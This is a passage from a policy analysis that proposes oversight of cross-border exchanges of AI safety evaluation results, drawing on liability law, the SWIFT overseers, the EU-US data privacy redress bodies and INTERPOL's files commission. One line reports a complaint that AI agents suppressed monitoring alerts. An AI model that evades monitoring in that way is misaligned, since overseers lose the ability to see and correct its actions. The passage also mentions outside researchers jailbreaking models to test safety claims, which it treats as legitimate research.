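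What a manufacturer knows also matters under Chinese law. Under the Civil Code, a manufacturer that discovers a defect after selling a product must take steps such as issuing a warning or a recall. If it knows about the defect but takes no effective action, and someone dies or suffers serious harm, the manufacturer can be liable for punitive damages. It is less certain that a Chinese court would treat an AI model as a product.

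### Whether the threat of lawsuits stops companies sharing

Companies may prefer not to receive warnings for this reason, and recent cases suggest that their fear is reasonable. Action News Jax quoted an accusation, made when Florida announced its suit, that OpenAI and Altman "ignored internal and external safety warnings". California's complaint also cites OpenAI's own reports, including one that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, so the state would have had less to quote if the company had disclosed less.

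Refusing warnings is risky. A company can be negligent if it should have known about a danger, and a court may judge it harshly for deliberately avoiding finding out. A warning can also help the recipient. If the recipient tests its model within a week, strengthens a safeguard and records why it went ahead, it has good evidence that it behaved reasonably.

The evidence that liability prevents sharing is weak. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their agreement without a special liability law for AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI published criticisms of each other's models. A rough natural experiment occurred in late 2025, when an American cybersecurity law lapsed and companies went about six weeks without its legal protection for sharing information about cyberattacks. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the effect on sharing was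 probably limited. But the lapse was short, and companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection, as it soon did.

Industry groups are more worried. In a July 2026 letter about Gold Eagle, a new US Treasury clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, they warned that another lapse in the cyber information-sharing law would put the whole programme at risk, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). They want the law renewed, so their warning is not independent evidence.

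Liability probably changes what companies write down more than whether they talk to each other. An engineer at developer A might telephone developer B instead of sending the evaluation transcripts, or A's lawyers might soften "your model probably has this flaw" to "you may wish to review this area". B would then learn less, and an auditor would have little to examine.

### The American cybersecurity shield

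The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the best existing model of a liability shield. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists protections in the Act beyond its antitrust exemption. Companies that follow the Act's rules can share cyber threat information without liability for disclosing related personal data. They keep trade secret protection and legal privilege for what they share, and freedom of information laws do not apply to it. The Act limits how federal agencies can use the information. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) adds that the Act overrides conflicting state laws.

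According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), the Act's current extension expires on 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but as of November the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address free speech.

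Critics of liability shields worry that companies will use them to escape liability for negligence. The 2015 Act partly avoids this because it bars lawsuits over sharing or receiving information but does not generally bar lawsuits over a company's failure to repair its own product. An earlier bill, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, would also have protected decisions companies made based on that information, which would have come much closer to excusing a company that read a warning and carelessly ignored it.

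But the 2015 Act also favors recipients by creating no duty to warn anyone or to act on information received. A victim would have to find that duty elsewhere, such as in ordinary negligence law, and might still have trouble using the warning the recipient received as evidence.

A law protecting the exchange of AI safety results should cover a developer that sends an honest warning and one that receives it, but not the recipient's later decision to ignore it. Courts should still have access to the sender's original test records, so that the sender cannot hide a bad result by sharing a copy. American patient safety law similarly protects reports that hospitals prepare for safety organisations, but not the underlying medical records.

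Even if an American liability shield covered A's biology score, a victim could still sue in Paris or Hangzhou. B and C would need similar protection from their own legislatures or have to accept the risk.

### Who could act if A's transfers went wrong

The table applies if A and C offer models in the EU and the companies agreed to arbitration in Singapore. "Personal data" means the Irish contractors' transcripts.

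| Failure | Transfer | Who could act, and where | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends a false or selective result | To B | B, in arbitration; California's Attorney General, in a state court; the AI Office, if A gave it the same misleading information | Damages; up to $1 million per violation; an EU fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
| | To C | C, in arbitration; the same American and EU authorities, but no Chinese regulator with much power over A | The same |
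| The recipient leaks or misuses the data | To B | A, in arbitration or a French court; a data protection authority, if personal data is involved | Damages; an urgent court order; a data protection fine |
| | To C | A, in arbitration, with enforcement through a Chinese court; the Irish regulator, mainly against A | Damages; suspension of further transfers |
| A sends the data unlawfully | To B | The Irish regulator, for personal data; the US Commerce Department, for controlled technology; competition authorities in the United States or EU | Suspension and fines; criminal penalties for wilful export violations |
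| | To C | The same authorities, and the US Justice Department for bulk data about Americans | The same, with a much greater chance of a prohibited transfer |
| The recipient ignores a true warning | To B | The AI Office, before or after harm; victims, in an EU court after harm | Mitigation, recall or a fine; compensation |
| | To C | The AI Office, for models on the EU market; the Cyberspace Administration, for public services in China; victims, in an EU or Chinese court | Restriction in the EU; suspension in China; compensation |

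## Joint oversight bodies and ombudsmen

If developer A sends developer B a false evaluation score, B can start arbitration or report A to the authorities in California or Brussels. Arbitration is slow and private, and the authorities act for the public rather than for B. An ombudsman could investigate B's complaint directly, but no ombudsman or joint oversight body appears to cover exchanges of evaluation data between AI developers, and nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for one.

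The closest thing to a proposal for a joint oversight body or ombudsman is the "cooperation mechanism" that signatories of the Paris Declaration may explore, but the text on Government.nl does not say that it would hear complaints. Other plans for new bodies, such as the one in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, concern how to test models rather than what developers tell each other.

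Governments have more experience with bank payment records, surveillance files and police notices than with AI safety evaluation results. All three cross borders and are too sensitive to publish, so someone has to check them on behalf of people who cannot see them.

### The overseers of SWIFT data

SWIFT is a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering it to hand over messages stored in the United States, so that analysts could trace terrorists' money. In January 2010 SWIFT began keeping part of the data only in Europe, so the Treasury needed the EU's agreement to get that part. The European Parliament rejected the first version of the agreement, and a revised one took effect that August.

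The agreement controls the data in four steps:

1. The Treasury asks SWIFT for certain types of message from certain regions and sends a copy of the request to Europol, the EU's police agency. SWIFT cannot deliver the data until Europol confirms that the request is as narrow as possible.
2. A Treasury analyst who wants to search the data must first enter a reason that links the search to terrorism.
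3. Overseers check every search. They can ask the analyst for a better reason or block the search. SWIFT appoints three of them and the European Commission appoints another.
4. Every few years, officials from both sides review the whole arrangement, and the Commission publishes a report.

The European Commission's *Joint Review Report* (2022) covers the three years to November 2021. The overseers checked all 29,807 searches, questioned 697 and blocked 114 because the search terms were too broad. They finished every check within one working day, and the Treasury passed on no results until they had finished. A delay that short would be tolerable when developers exchange AI evaluation results, even for an urgent warning.

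The low number of blocked searches could mean that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient. The EU's review team tried to find out by checking 20 randomly chosen searches, and found no breaches. But if 1 per cent of all searches had broken the rules, a sample of 20 would have included none of them about 82 per cent of the time. The team also could not see some classified details in its sample.

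Europol has a conflict of interest because it decides whether each American request is narrow enough and also receives almost half of the leads that the searches produce. It approved requests in an average of two days and did not ask for further information on any of the 33 it received. The Commission attributes this to better paperwork from the Treasury, which may be right, but Europol benefits from the data and so has little reason to ask for less of it.

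The reviewers found two problems with how the Treasury deleted data. The Treasury must delete data it has not used within five years, but in September 2020 it discovered that it still held some older data. Staff had saved this data by accident while moving files between storage systems, even though independent auditors were watching them copy the files. Analysts could not search the data, and the auditors watched the Treasury delete it a week later. The reviewers were less satisfied about messages that analysts had opened briefly and never used, because the Treasury could not assure the reviewers that it ever deleted those messages.

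Members of the EU team had to sign non-disclosure agreements with criminal or civil penalties, and they could read some documents only at the Treasury. The Treasury also read the report before publication to identify classified information. The team said the published version still includes every issue it found.

Individual complaints contributed almost nothing to oversight. Someone who suspects a breach can ask whether the US Treasury respected her rights, but she cannot find out whether it holds her data. By the time of the review, nobody had sought redress from the United States since the agreement began in 2010. People rarely complain about searches they don't know about, so the system depends on overseers who investigate without waiting for a complaint.

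The United States probably accepted a European overseer inside its Treasury because it needed data held in Europe. The EU also gained, as European authorities sent the Treasury 508 requests during the three years and received 47,845 leads in reply. An overseer for A, B and C would require a similar bargain.

### The Privacy Shield Ombudsperson and the court that replaced it

Privacy Shield was a 2016 arrangement that let companies send personal data from the EU to the United States. Many Europeans feared that American intelligence agencies would read the data, so the US government created an Ombudsperson, a senior State Department official who would look into complaints. Complainants would learn that the agencies had either obeyed the law or corrected any breach, but not whether the agencies had ever watched them.

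The EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield in its 2020 Schrems II ruling, partly because of weaknesses in the Ombudsperson's office. The US Secretary of State appointed the Ombudsperson, who reported to the Secretary and had no special protection against dismissal. The Court also found nothing to show that the Ombudsperson could issue decisions binding on the intelligence agencies. The US government had promised that the agencies would correct any breach, but this was a political promise that complainants could not enforce.

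In October 2022 President Biden replaced the Ombudsperson with a two-stage procedure. A European complains through her national data protection authority, and a civil liberties officer in the US intelligence service investigates. The complainant can then ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the result. Three judges from outside the government read the classified file and make a decision that binds the agencies. A special advocate with a security clearance argues the complainant's side but cannot tell her what is in the file.

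The Review Court is much stronger than the Ombudsperson, but it belongs to the executive branch, and a president could change or abolish it with another order. The Attorney General appoints its judges for four-year terms and can dismiss them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity. The complainant does not have to prove that anyone watched her, which removes one of the main obstacles in the SWIFT agreement. But she receives a standard reply that the judges either found no violation or ordered a remedy, so she never learns which.

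Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the new arrangement, but the EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains that the General Court considered the Review Court an independent tribunal because of the strict rules on appointing its judges. The General Court also held that agencies do not need a judge's permission before collecting data in bulk, as long as a judge can review the collection afterwards.

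The judgment may not last. Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice (Official Journal of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025), which does not appear to have ruled yet. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) notes that the Court of Justice has been more sceptical than the General Court and struck down both previous arrangements. noyb, the campaign group founded by Max Schrems, who brought the earlier cases, called Latombe's challenge narrow and predicted that a broader one would succeed (*EU-US Data Transfers*). Lawfare similarly suggested that the result may reflect weak arguments more than a strong framework.

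The General Court judged the arrangement as it stood in 2023. The European Commission's first review found that the American authorities had put all the elements of the arrangement in place, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*. But in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American watchdog that is supposed to review how complaints are handled. That left the board with too few members to make formal decisions. Rules that protect the judges are a weaker safeguard if a government can disable the body that checks their work.

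### INTERPOL's complaints commission

INTERPOL lets police forces in 196 countries share information such as records of suspects and stolen documents. A red notice asks police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest a person. Some governments have used red notices against critics and business rivals, so INTERPOL has a Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF). Anyone can ask the CCF what data INTERPOL holds about them and request that the data be corrected or deleted.

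The CCF considered five requests from individuals at its 1986 session, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *INTERPOL's CCF Annual Activity Report for 2024* (2026). It received 975 admissible requests in 2017 and 2,586 in 2024. A reform that took effect in March 2017 made the CCF's findings binding on INTERPOL, as the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2017) noted in a draft resolution.

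The CCF often rules against governments. *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara* (2025) reported that about 60 per cent of the deletion requests the CCF decided concerned data that broke INTERPOL's rules. This share cannot be applied to all notices, because people with strong cases are more likely to complain. It also includes cases in which the police force that supplied the data did not cooperate. In the harder cases that the full commission decided at its sessions, 65 per cent of the data complied with the rules.

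The CCF can treat a government's failure to answer its questions as a reason to delete the data, which seems to give governments an incentive to answer. Grossman Young & Hammond's *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL's CCF* reports that the share of data found to comply rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. McHenry and Kamara attribute part of the recent rise to fewer police forces ignoring the CCF's questions.

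But the CCF can decide only whether the data follow INTERPOL's rules, not whether the facts behind a notice are true. An AI ombudsman with the same limit could tell B whether A had filled in the right form, but not whether A's model had succeeded in 300 of 1,000 attempts.

The CCF is also slow and often misses its deadlines. It has four months to decide a request for access and nine months for a request for deletion, though it can extend both periods. It closed a record 2,717 requests in 2024 but still had a large backlog, and McHenry and Kamara expected worse delays in 2025.

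The most detailed criticism comes from the European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA), whose defence lawyers represent people trying to get notices removed and so have an interest in easier rules. ECBA's *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026) explains that the CCF asks the government that issued the notice to respond to the complaint, but usually shows the complainant that response only in the final decision, when it is too late to correct a false statement. She cannot appeal to another body and can only ask the same chamber to reconsider on limited grounds.

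When a complaint succeeds, INTERPOL deletes its own copy of the notice, but nobody systematically checks whether national police forces delete theirs. The ECBA says that this has led police to detain people unnecessarily. A government can also withdraw a notice when it is about to lose the case. The CCF then refuses to examine the deleted data, so the government avoids a ruling that it broke the rules.

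The CCF's decisions are confidential, although INTERPOL publishes some anonymised versions in *CCF sessions and decisions*. The ECBA counted 64 published extracts out of thousands of cases decided. Complainants and governments therefore have few examples of how the CCF interprets its rules.

Governments nominate the CCF's members, and INTERPOL's General Assembly elects them. According to DT Next's *India's Padmini Singh elected to key Interpol oversight panel*, in 2026 the Assembly elected Padmini Singh, director of prosecution at India's Central Bureau of Investigation, which is also India's INTERPOL office. She has almost three decades of legal experience, and members must withdraw from cases involving their own country. But a complainant might reasonably doubt that someone from an agency that sends data to INTERPOL will be strict with similar agencies in other countries.

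The most serious accusation concerns Vitalie Pirlog, a former chairman of the CCF. Disclose's *Moldovan affair* describes an alleged corruption scheme that helped fugitives get rid of red notices. Radio Moldova reported that Pirlog was extradited to France and charged, but no court is known to have convicted him. If the allegations are true, complainants corrupted the office, not governments. An AI ombudsman would also need protection from complainants as well as from those they complain about.

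### What the successful arrangements had in common

| Condition | SWIFT overseers | Privacy Shield Ombudsperson | Data Protection Review Court | INTERPOL's CCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | SWIFT appoints three and the Commission one | The Secretary of State appointed the official, who had no special protection against dismissal | The Attorney General appoints judges but can dismiss them only for serious reasons | Governments nominate and elect members |
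| Access to secret material | Every search and the reason for it | Through other government watchdogs and agencies | The classified file | INTERPOL's files, and whatever the police force supplies |
| Binding decisions | Can block a search | No | Yes, on intelligence agencies | Yes, on INTERPOL, but not on national police databases |
| Enough information to complain | Overseers need no complaint | The complainant did not learn whether anyone had watched her | She does not need proof, and an advocate sees the file for her | She can ask for the data, but often sees the reply too late |
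| Published reasons | Statistics and joint reviews | None in individual cases | A standard reply to the complainant | A small selection of anonymised decisions |

Independence achieves little without access to the evidence, as an independent ombudsman who saw only A's edited transcripts would know no more than B. The power to make binding decisions also depends on where the data is. The SWIFT overseers can block a search because they work where the analysts run it, and the CCF can delete a notice from INTERPOL's database but not from a police computer in another country.

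An ombudsman for developers would have no parliament to back it, so it should control access to the shared data. If an independent host stored the evaluation harness and transcripts, the ombudsman could cut off a company's access without a court order, but it could not take back what people had already read or downloaded.

### An ombudsman for evaluation data

A, B and C could create the office through their sharing agreement. It would have only the powers they gave it, but they could make accepting those powers a condition of receiving any data. The agreement should also let people who did not sign it bring complaints to the office.

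| Who complains | Example | How they might find out | What the ombudsman could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipient that received a false result | A sent B the lowest of four scores | B tests A's released model and gets a much higher score | A must disclose all four runs and correct the result for every recipient |
| A sender whose data the recipient misused | B built A's harness into a product | A hidden marker appears in B's files, or an employee reports it | Suspension of B's access, deletion and an audit |
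| A tester | A sent C transcripts with her name on them | A must tell her who receives her data | Deletion from the shared files, and referral to the Irish regulator |
| An employee | A manager left a bad run out of the report | Direct knowledge | An investigation that protects the employee's identity |
| An affected member of the public | B ignored a warning before an attack | A published register of warnings and responses | A public finding on whether B received the warning and responded |

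Suppose developer A tells developer B that A's model succeeded in 30 per cent of 1,000 attempts at a safety test. After A releases the model, B gets permission to repeat the test and records 86 successes in 200 attempts, or 43 per cent. The gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. B complains, and the ombudsman asks for the scheduling records from A's computers, which list three earlier runs with higher scores.

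A might have a good explanation for the earlier runs. B should see it and be able to answer it before the ombudsman decides, which would avoid one of the CCF's worst faults. If the explanation contains trade secrets, B's outside lawyers or an independent expert could read it instead. They would act much like the special advocate in the Review Court, but could at least tell B whether the disputed score was wrong.

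The ombudsman should finish the case even if A corrects the score the day before the decision. Otherwise, A would risk nothing by sending a flattering score and correcting it only if someone noticed. The public version of the decision should name A and explain what it did wrong, but leave out hazardous details and release plans.

To do this work, the ombudsman would need the original logs, access to the hosted files, the right to interview staff, and people who could run an evaluation. Because of the export rules, it may have to rely on a small team with the right nationalities or licences to review the 50 hazardous transcripts.

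The ombudsman should not be able to order a company to delay a model. Competition authorities would probably object if rival developers created an office that could hold back one of their products. If the ombudsman found that B had ignored a serious warning, it should tell the AI Office or another regulator, which could require B to reduce the risk. Claims for money could go to the arbitrators in Singapore.

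Outside testers need extra protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* points out that AI companies' terms forbid researchers to jailbreak models, even to look for security threats. Someone who jailbroke A's model and proved its safety score wrong would have to admit breaking A's terms to complain. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for a legal safe harbour. Members should promise not to sue or ban a tester who acts in good faith and reports the result privately.

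### Who would pay

INTERPOL raised the CCF's annual budget from €2.5 million in 2024 to €4 million in 2025, according to Kingsley Napley. The 2024 budget was about €920 for each request the CCF closed. An AI ombudsman would receive far fewer complaints, but each could take weeks of expert work, so the total cost might be similar. Several large developers could easily share €4 million a year.

Industry money could still threaten the office's independence. The Council on Foreign Relations wants only neutral, non-industry money to pay for the specifications that define what counts as safe. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* instead proposes that developers pay into a common assessment fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start.

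A common fund seems the better way to finance a complaints office, because the companies that benefit from the exchange should pay for the office, and a government grant would make C suspicious. Each company should pay its share several years in advance, with no refund if it leaves, so that it cannot punish the ombudsman for an unwelcome decision by cutting the budget.

### Employees who report

Employees are likely to be the most important source of complaints, because they may know about a missing test run. California and the EU already have laws to protect them, and governments promised confidential channels in the Paris Declaration.

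California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee each month what it is doing about the report.

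If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But SB 53 may not cover an engineer who maintains A's computing cluster and could see the missing runs in the scheduling records, because assessing safety risks may not be part of her job. It also does not cover a contractor, who is not an employee. Both would have to rely on other laws, which may not fit the facts as well.

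The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and people who have left the company. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. Someone who reasonably believes her information is true can report it inside the company or go straight to an authority. She can usually go public only if the authority fails to act in time, or if she has good reason to fear imminent danger, retaliation or a cover-up. If the company penalizes her after she reports, it has to prove that it did so for another reason.

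The AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025. People can use it in any official EU language and exchange messages with the office while remaining anonymous. For about the first eight months, however, the EU's whistleblower directive did not protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act.

An Irish contractor who knew that A had given the AI Office a selective result would therefore have a safe place to report it. If A had sent that result only to B, she would be less protected, because misleading a competitor does not necessarily breach the AI Act.

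Whistleblower protections in the United States and the EU would not automatically cover reports to a new ombudsman. SB 53 lists who may receive a protected report, and a private international office is not on the list. The EU directive protects reports to authorities that governments have chosen to receive them. American trade secret law protects people who confidentially give secrets to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, but not people who give them to a private ombudsman.

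Until legislators change this, the sharing agreement should forbid companies from punishing or suing anyone who complains to the ombudsman. An employee could enforce that promise only if the agreement gave her the right to do so. Before she hands over any documents, the ombudsman should tell her that a report to the Attorney General or the AI Office may protect her better.

Employees of C would be in the weakest position. A contract that C signed with A and B might formally protect their jobs, but it could not protect them from prosecution if they sent Chinese state secrets or restricted data to an office abroad. The ombudsman should not encourage them to send documents unless a Chinese lawyer has confirmed that doing so is lawful.

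### If China took no part

The United States and China both belong to INTERPOL, which *Beyond geopolitical divides* (2026), an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, praised as a place where rival powers still work together against crime. Both countries want help finding fugitives, and neither has to give INTERPOL control of its police. A joint body for AI could also start with something both governments want, such as warnings about biological weapons, and control only the files that developers choose to share.

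If the Chinese government did not join, C could still sign the agreement as a company and would have the same right as B to complain about a false score. The ombudsman could then investigate A's records in California and order A to correct the score.

Complaints against C would be harder to investigate because C might need official permission to give its records to the ombudsman, particularly if the authorities regarded the office as part of a foreign government. The ombudsman could partly address this by following the CCF's approach to silence. If C did not reply, the ombudsman could suspend C's access to A's private files, but it should not declare that C had misused them, because Chinese law might have prevented C from replying.

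C should keep receiving urgent public-safety warnings during a suspension. It should also nominate some of the people who hear cases, and the office should be in a country acceptable to all sides. If only Americans and Europeans ran the office, C would have good reason to regard a suspension as an act of commercial rivalry. These measures would make the office fairer, but they would not let anyone inspect C's servers in Hangzhou.

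### Whether an ombudsman would be worth having

Decisions on complaints often come too late. If the ombudsman took nine months, as the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF) is allowed to for deletion requests, developer A might have replaced the disputed model before the decision. A leak is worse, because a decision cannot undo the disclosure of a weapons protocol. The ombudsman should therefore be able to suspend access on the day it receives a credible complaint, and should decide most disputes about scores within 30 days.

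Even 30 days would be too slow to prevent all harm, so the exchange also needs overseers like those who check SWIFT searches. They could review each request to open the 50 hazardous transcripts and refuse any without a clear safety purpose. With three recipients and a handful of readers, this would be far less work than checking almost 30,000 searches. The ombudsman would deal with false scores and ignored warnings, because the overseers couldn't detect these by monitoring who opens a file.

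Capture is a real risk, partly because few people understand frontier evaluations and many of those who do have worked for the developers. The ECBA recommends a public register of CCF members' interests, and staggered terms so that members do not all leave at once. An AI ombudsman should also serve a single term of perhaps six years and be barred from working for a member company for two years afterwards. Neither A nor B alone should be able to dismiss the ombudsman. Publishing full reasons for decisions would help most, since outside experts could then notice if one company kept winning weak cases.

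The strongest objection to an ombudsman created by contract is that the AI Office and California's Attorney General already have powers it could not match. But these authorities don't have to investigate B's complaint, can't easily help C, and are unlikely to tell a rival developer what they found in A's records.

Whether developers need a permanent ombudsman's office depends on how many of them take part. If only two exchange results, a good contract, an auditor and an arbitrator would probably be enough. An ombudsman becomes more useful once a dozen companies from several countries share results regularly, because one misleading score could affect all of them and no single recipient would want to pay for the investigation. The companies could begin with a part-time ombudsman and two or three overseers, and expand the office if people use it.
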